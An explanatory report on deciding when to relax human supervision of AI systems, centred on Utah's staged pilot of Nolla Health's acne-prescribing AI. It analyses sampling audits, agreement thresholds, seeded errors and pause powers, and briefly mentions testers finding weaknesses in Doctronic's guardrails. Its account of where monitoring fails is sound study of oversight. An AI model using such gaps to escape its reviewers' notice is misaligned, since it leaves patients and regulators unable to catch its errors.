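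Small budgeting errors cost much less than large ones. Cutting spending from $3 million to $2 million raises the expected cost by only about $0.7 million a year, so a company that trims its budget a little and watches the results is not taking a great risk. The formula also assumes that protection disappears as soon as the money stops. In practice it may fade slowly, as it did with neglected maintenance at the Texas City refinery, giving managers even more quiet months in which to conclude wrongly that the cut was safe.

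### Losses that fall on other people

A company can also spend too little on security when it understands its security record perfectly, because it doesn't bear the whole loss from a breach. If criminals steal a hospital's records, many of the victims are patients, and criminals who break into a supplier may use its connections to reach its customers.

Suppose the company in the model would pay only $25 million of the $100 million loss. It would then be best for the company to spend ln(5), or about $1.6 million, which leaves a yearly risk of 4% instead of 1%. If it would pay $5 million or less, its best choice is to spend nothing. A good record doesn't affect these results, and a correct estimate of the danger wouldn't change them.

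Companies seem to give other people's losses little weight. Executives told Gordon and colleagues in interviews that they barely considered these losses, if at all, in security decisions, although answers to the later survey were closer to neutral. The losses that companies bear themselves can be modest. A review that Bana and colleagues cite found that listed firms' share prices fell by only about 0.3% after a breach, and only briefly, except in a few catastrophic cases. Executives may have more to lose than shareholders, since major breaches often lead to changes in senior management.

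Companies that adopt AI also depend on their suppliers for much of the evidence about incidents. IBM warns that AI systems may rely on outside platforms that the companies using them can't fully see into. A company with a 1% yearly risk of a breach would learn little from its own record, but among 100 such companies with independent risks, there is a 63% chance of at least one breach in a year. A supplier that serves all 100 could warn the others when one is breached.

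Shared information would also weaken the case for waiting. In the example of the security consultants, a company that waited a month to find out for itself whether its losses would be high or low would have an expected net saving of $600,000. If it could learn this from others on the first day, its expected net saving would be $700,000, and it would be protected from the start if the losses were going to be high.

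But each company would rather learn from others' breaches than reveal its own, and disclosure could expose it to lawsuits. Firms in the survey by Gordon and colleagues, especially the larger ones, said they would share more if the government limited their liability. An AI supplier may have a stronger reason for silence, because customers it warns about a weakness in its product might stop buying it.

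## A prescribing AI in Utah: deciding when to loosen supervision

Nolla Health, a New York start-up, began a pilot in Utah on October 5, 2026, in which its AI writes first prescriptions for acne. Physicians are due to check fewer of these prescriptions as the record grows, provided the company meets conditions it agreed with the state beforehand. By contrast, a company can trim its security budget after a few years without incidents and never state what evidence would justify the cut. The Utah pilot is meant to reduce supervision after good results, so the question is whether the results the state requires are strong enough to justify doing so.

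### How the pilot works

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive a state rule for one company and one product, for up to 12 months at a time, to learn whether the rule should change. The agency that regulates the industry must agree. According to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), patients in the program answer a questionnaire, scan their face from five angles and get a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes. The introductory price is $4.99 a month.

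The AI can prescribe only a short list of low-risk treatments applied to the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. Under the rules in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it can't prescribe pills, hormones or isotretinoin, a powerful acne drug. It also has "hard stops", fixed rules that make it refuse patients or pass them to a physician if they are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or have severe acne.

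The Office and the company describe three stages:

| Stage | Patients | What physicians check | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before it goes out | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | The AI prescribes directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | A monthly audit of at least 10% of prescriptions, plus every case with a reported side effect | Until the pilot ends |

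(Other accounts differ. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports daily reviews in the second stage and a weekly sample in the third.)

To move up a stage, Nolla needs at least 95% agreement between the AI and physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The Office also requires that the AI never miss a hard stop. Nolla sends the state a safety summary every month and a fuller report every quarter, covering agreement rates, hard stops, complaints and how often the AI passed a patient to a human. Nolla must report a severe adverse event, a data breach or a critical system failure within 24 hours. Any of these immediately pauses the AI's independent prescribing and returns the service to full physician review.

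Nolla keeps its legal liability. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars the company from using its terms of service to disclaim responsibility for harm. Every prescription also goes out under a licensed physician's name, even in the third stage, when no physician will have read most of them. That physician therefore has a personal reason to want the checks to work.

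Utah can't waive federal law, though. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises the question of whether the system is a medical device that needs federal review.

### What 100 or 500 patients can show

By the rule of three, 100 patients without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%, and 500 with a rate of up to about 0.6%. These limits assume that reviewers catch every error. If they catch half, the limits double to about 6% and 1.2%.

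An AI that seriously harmed one patient in 1,000 would still have a 61% chance of seriously harming none of the first 500. The requirement of no serious adverse events can screen out a very dangerous system, but it can't show that such events are rare enough for a service with tens of thousands of patients.

The 95% agreement rule gives more information because disagreements are more common. It allows five disagreements in 100 cases. An AI whose recommendations physicians would reject 8% of the time in the long run still has an 18% chance of passing, while one with a 4% rejection rate has a 21% chance of failing by bad luck. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in earlier real cases, so its system could plausibly fail this test once.

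More cases would make the test better at distinguishing the two systems. With 300 cases and 15 permitted disagreements, the worse system's chance of passing falls to about 3%, and the better one's chance of failing falls to about 15%. The Office says a pilot must show 95% agreement over "hundreds of cases" before it leaves the first stage. A hundred patients can supply hundreds of cases only if each needs several decisions, and repeated decisions about the same face are not independent.

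The agreement rate also doesn't directly measure error, because two dermatologists may choose different creams for the same patient without either being wrong, and a physician may share the AI's mistake. An agreement rate of 96% could be excellent or poor, depending on how often physicians disagree with each other. Nolla's first stage could provide that figure, since two physicians judge each case separately.

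An agreement rate also counts all disagreements equally, whether they are about the strength of a cream or about a patient who should never have received it. Doctronic, a company whose AI renews existing prescriptions in an earlier Utah pilot, sorts its disagreements by medical risk. The disagreements in its first two monthly reports ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

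Utah set a higher standard for a third company, Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires more than 98% agreement on Legion's first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, which allows at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second. A higher standard makes sense for psychiatric drugs, and it is also easier to meet because a physician has already chosen the medicine and the AI only decides whether to continue it.

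Evidence from before the launch can make results from 100 patients more convincing. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical advisor, says the company first tested the system on more than 10,000 cases. If independent physicians judged those cases, and the cases resembled those of Utah's patients, they are much better evidence about common errors than the first stage can provide. But TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* cites an analysis in *JAMA Health Forum* that found limited pre-launch evidence for Utah's Doctronic pilot, though it credited the pilot with meaningful guardrails.

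### How many errors happen before a sample finds one

The third stage depends on sampling, and with a small sample, a problem can go undetected for a long time. Suppose the AI makes an error in 0.5% of prescriptions and a physician checks 20 random prescriptions a week. The chance that all 20 are correct is 0.995^20, or 90.5%, so the physician has about a 9.5% chance of finding an error in any week. On average, the physician would take about ten weeks to find the first one.

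If the AI writes 2,000 prescriptions a week, it makes about 100 errors in 10 weeks. There is a 1 in 20 chance that the audit would find no errors in the first 30 weeks, even though the AI would have made about 300.

Utah's rule does much better at this volume because it sets a minimum share instead of a fixed number. A tenth of 2,000 prescriptions a week is about 870 a month, and a sample of that size has a nearly 99% chance of including at least one error.

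If physicians check a random share f of prescriptions and recognise a share d of the errors they see, they catch each error with probability f × d. On average, the first one they catch is error number 1/(f × d).

| Share of prescriptions checked | Errors by the first detection, if reviewers recognise all they see | If they recognise half |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 2 |
| 10% | 10 | 20 |
| 1% | 100 | 200 |

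The formula doesn't include the number of prescriptions, so a service that grows tenfold while still checking 10% of them will make about the same number of errors before the first detection, and will reach that point sooner. If it instead keeps checking 20 prescriptions a week, it will make ten times as many errors before the first detection.

The table leaves out the wait for the next audit. At 2,000 prescriptions a week, the AI would make about 43 errors in the month before its first monthly audit, so a busy service should also audit more often. Patients will reveal some errors in their weekly check-ins, and Fadul told KSL that those who aren't getting the results they want go to a clinician.

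Whether 100 errors are acceptable depends on how much harm each one does. If a physician's check costs $5 and the error rate is 0.5%, checking every prescription before it goes out costs $1,000 for each error prevented, or $2,000 if the physician notices only half of them. A wrong acne cream usually means irritated skin or a few wasted weeks, and the patient can stop using it. Preventing that is probably not worth $1,000 of a physician's time. If each error caused $1 million of harm, the same $1,000 would prevent harm worth a thousand times as much.

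Sampling is also unsuited to catastrophic harm, because it lets some errors happen and uses the first ones it catches to prevent the rest. If the error is a wrong cream, a correction can still help many other patients, but after a catastrophe it is too late. Sampling is also a poor defence against a faulty update that gives every patient the wrong treatment on the same day, because the monthly audit would find the problem only after the treatments had gone out.

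Most of the safety of Nolla's pilot comes from the list of drugs and the hard stops, which apply from the first patient and don't loosen as the record grows. The Office says it is less willing to test a use at all as the harm from a wrong answer gets worse and harder to undo. This will matter if Nolla expands. Fadul hopes to treat patients from the age of 13, and the company is exploring birth control. A year of harmless acne prescriptions would show that Nolla's identity checks and record-keeping work, but it would be weak evidence about whether it can safely prescribe a drug that can cause blood clots in some women.

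### The case for loosening

Full supervision would be hard to sustain at Nolla's price. If a check costs $5, one reviewed prescription a month uses up a patient's whole fee, and the first stage requires two physicians. Checking one prescription in ten would cost 50 cents per prescription on average. Nolla may well charge more later, but a cheap service probably depends on reaching the third stage, so the company has a strong financial interest in passing the tests.

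Reducing physician review could also benefit patients. Zach Boyd, who directs the Office, points to long waits, high prices and a shortage of health workers. Fadul argues that dermatologists should spend their time on melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, instead of routine acne. At three minutes each, 2,000 reviews a week would take 100 hours of physicians' time. If physicians would otherwise spend that time on people with suspicious moles, reviewing every acne prescription could do more harm than it prevents.

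The stakes may be higher for refills, because people who run out of medicine can become seriously ill. Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle said that patients' failure to take medication as prescribed causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the US (Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*). Pavelle has a commercial interest in the figure, and people also skip medicine for reasons that faster refills won't fix, such as cost and side effects. But preventing even a small share of those deaths could justify some errors.

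After Doctronic's first three months, the Office had only anecdotes about its benefits, because it had scheduled most measures of benefit for later phases, once safety was better established. Putting safety first is understandable, but it means the state may have to decide whether to accept more risk before it knows how much patients gain. Measuring waiting times and symptoms starting with the first patient would make that decision easier at little extra risk.

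Supervision can also work badly. A physician who approves hundreds of correct prescriptions in a row may start to skim, as programmers do with permission prompts, and two physicians may each rely on the other to catch errors. Public Citizen (2026), an American consumer group, objects that staged pilots lead to "episodic rather than continuous" human review. Continuous review is better if the reviewers stay alert, especially when they can stop a prescription before it goes out. But a physician who looks at every case and notices one error in ten finds no more errors than one who reads a tenth of the cases carefully and notices every error in them. A requirement for more review therefore needs some evidence that the reviewers are catching errors.

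### Designing the decision to move up a stage

Under Utah's rules, a company can expand only if it meets its benchmarks and the state approves. The Doctronic pilot shows that a clean record doesn't automatically bring less supervision. After about three months without a reported serious incident, the pilot was still in its first phase, in which a licensed practitioner authorises every request. During those months, outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, though the Office judged that the guardrails greatly limited the danger to ordinary users.

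Requiring evidence before loosening supervision means that patients wait longer for a good system that fails by chance. The requirement can also be ineffective if a company may simply try again. An AI with an 8% disagreement rate has an 18% chance of passing Nolla's test once, but about a 45% chance of passing at least one of three attempts. A retry should therefore need a larger sample or an explanation of what has changed. As another precaution, Barkett and colleagues recommend that people imagine before deployment that the system has failed and work out which decisions could have caused the failure. This takes only a few hours and may reveal a danger that the benchmarks don't cover, though a hurried team can easily treat it as a formality.

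The evidence also has to cover the uses that will lose supervision. Doctronic's agreement originally let it advance after 250 prescriptions in total, although its list has about 190 drugs, an average of little more than one prescription per drug. A few common drugs could have supplied nearly all the evidence. The Office has since changed the rule so that each group of medications advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group. It also removed two drugs, butalbital and flecainide, from the list. The new rule delays the less common drugs, perhaps for a long time, but the old rule would have produced the least evidence about them.

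Monitoring should grow with use for the reasons in the sampling example, and auditing a fixed percentage of prescriptions is a good start here. But a random sample contains few unusual patients. If one patient in 500 has a second skin disease, an audit of 870 prescriptions will include about two such patients. Auditors can check more of these cases, then adjust for the extra ones when they estimate the overall error rate.

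#### Measuring whether reviewers catch errors

The most direct way to measure the reviewing physicians' detection rate is with seeded errors, which are prescriptions with known mistakes, secretly added to their queue to see how many they catch. Airport security does this with software that adds fake images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags. Anthropic also used this method to test permission prompts, replacing one harmless command with a dangerous one.

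Reviewers need to catch 59 out of 59 planted errors to show with 95% confidence that they catch at least 95% of them, because reviewers with a lower detection rate would catch all 59 less than 5% of the time. Adding 59 prescriptions with planted errors to a monthly audit of 870 would increase the work by about 7%. If reviewers catch only half of the planted errors, the auditors should double their estimate of the real error rate, and the state has a good reason to delay the next stage.

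The method fails if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones. Planting errors also affects how reviewers behave. With 59 planted errors and about four real ones, they see far more bad prescriptions than usual, which probably keeps them alert. The measured rate applies only while the planting continues, so a company shouldn't run the test once and rely on the result for years. The company also needs a reliable way to remove the planted prescriptions before they reach a pharmacy. Utah has outside auditors who test the AI's guardrails, and planted errors would add a test of the physicians.

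Nolla's first stage has two reviewers, which makes it easier to estimate how many errors go unnoticed. Suppose one physician finds eight errors and the other finds six, including four that the first also found. The second physician caught half of the errors the first found, and the first caught two-thirds of those the second found. If they worked independently, the chance that both miss a given error is 1/2 × 1/3, or one in six. Together they found ten different errors, so the estimated total is 12 and they probably missed two. But some errors are hard for everyone to see, so the true number missed is likely to be higher. The calculation also requires Nolla to record each physician's verdict before either sees the other's.

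#### Near misses, budgets and new versions

For Nolla, a useful count of near misses would be the number of times a physician stopped a prescription for a patient the rules exclude. Collecting such counts takes little effort, but people stop recording them honestly if a low number earns a reward. Utah seems to have recognised this. It treats passing a patient to a human as the tool working correctly, and the Office says it writes agreements so that a company gains nothing by referring fewer patients. A count also needs a consequence, such as sending the service back a stage after two such near misses in a month. Then nobody would have to argue about how much the near misses mattered while the overall figures looked good.

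Committing money to audits before the results are known protects them from cuts after a run of good months. For example, Nolla and Utah could agree to put a payment for auditing into a separate account with every prescription. Unlike a fixed yearly sum, this would grow with use. But some of the money may be wasted if the system is very safe, so the budget should have a review date, and Nolla and Utah should agree in advance on what evidence would justify a cut.

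When the AI changes, a company can build on its existing record by running the new version on its 500 stored cases and asking physicians to judge those where the answer changed. If the two versions differ on 3%, physicians would judge 15 cases, which might take an hour. This test can't show how the new version handles situations absent from the stored cases, so a large change should also bring back full review for a while. That requirement may lead companies to put off useful updates or describe them as minor. Nolla's agreement restricts it to the service described in its written proposal, and all parties must sign any amendment. But an update can change an AI's decisions without changing that description, so a rule should cover model updates themselves.

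#### Who can stop the pilot

Someone outside the company also needs the power to stop the system. Utah can end an agreement at any time and for any reason. The automatic pause is useful too, because it takes effect without anyone having to argue for it. But it depends mainly on Nolla reporting the event that triggers it, and a patient who has a bad reaction may go to another doctor who doesn't know about the pilot.

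Returning to full review also requires enough physicians. After a year of sampling, a service with 2,000 prescriptions a week may have only enough staff to check 200, so a pause would leave most patients waiting. Paying physicians to be available is expensive when nothing is going wrong, but without them the company and the state would both have a reason to avoid a pause.

The Office is meant both to protect the public and to foster innovation, and these roles could conflict. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical board signed a letter strongly recommending that the Doctronic pilot be suspended immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that the state had gone ahead without consulting it. The Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The pilot continued, and the state later released five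 months of results in which human clinicians mostly agreed with the AI (TechTarget, *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*).

Those results give some support to the decision to continue, although high agreement doesn't resolve the board's complaint about who should review a pilot before it begins. The board has since set up a working group that meets regularly with the Office and comments on new proposals, and KSL reports that board members took part in developing Nolla's pilot. Barkett and colleagues recommend that organisations document safety objections, respond to them in writing and escalate them through a separate chain of command. The board got a written response quickly, but the board could only recommend a halt. Giving it a veto would also have a drawback, since physicians may have a professional interest in limiting competition from AI.

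### Deployment history in laboratory frameworks and EU law

The leading AI laboratories' frameworks rely less on a system's record in use than Utah does. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, bases its requirements mainly on a model's capabilities, so a year without incidents doesn't lower those requirements. This suits severe harms, for which waiting to learn from errors is unacceptable. But testing a model's capabilities doesn't show whether the people and monitors supervising it would notice a failure. Laboratories can also relax their frameworks on their own, whereas Nolla needs the state's signature to change its terms.

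The EU's AI Act uses deployment history mainly to find problems. It requires an assessment of high-risk systems before sale, then continued monitoring and reports of serious incidents. The EU is introducing these rules in phases. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, so the old version's record isn't enough by itself. However, if a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the developer planned and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial. The Act also requires human oversight in proportion to the risk, but it has no timetable like Utah's for reducing that oversight after a period without problems.

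The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to report serious incidents. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models, a developer can do less testing of a new model if it is similar to an earlier one that the developer has good grounds to consider safe, and no more capable in the ways that matter. Harmless use of the earlier model can help show that it is safe, but the developer also has to understand both models well enough to show that they are alike.
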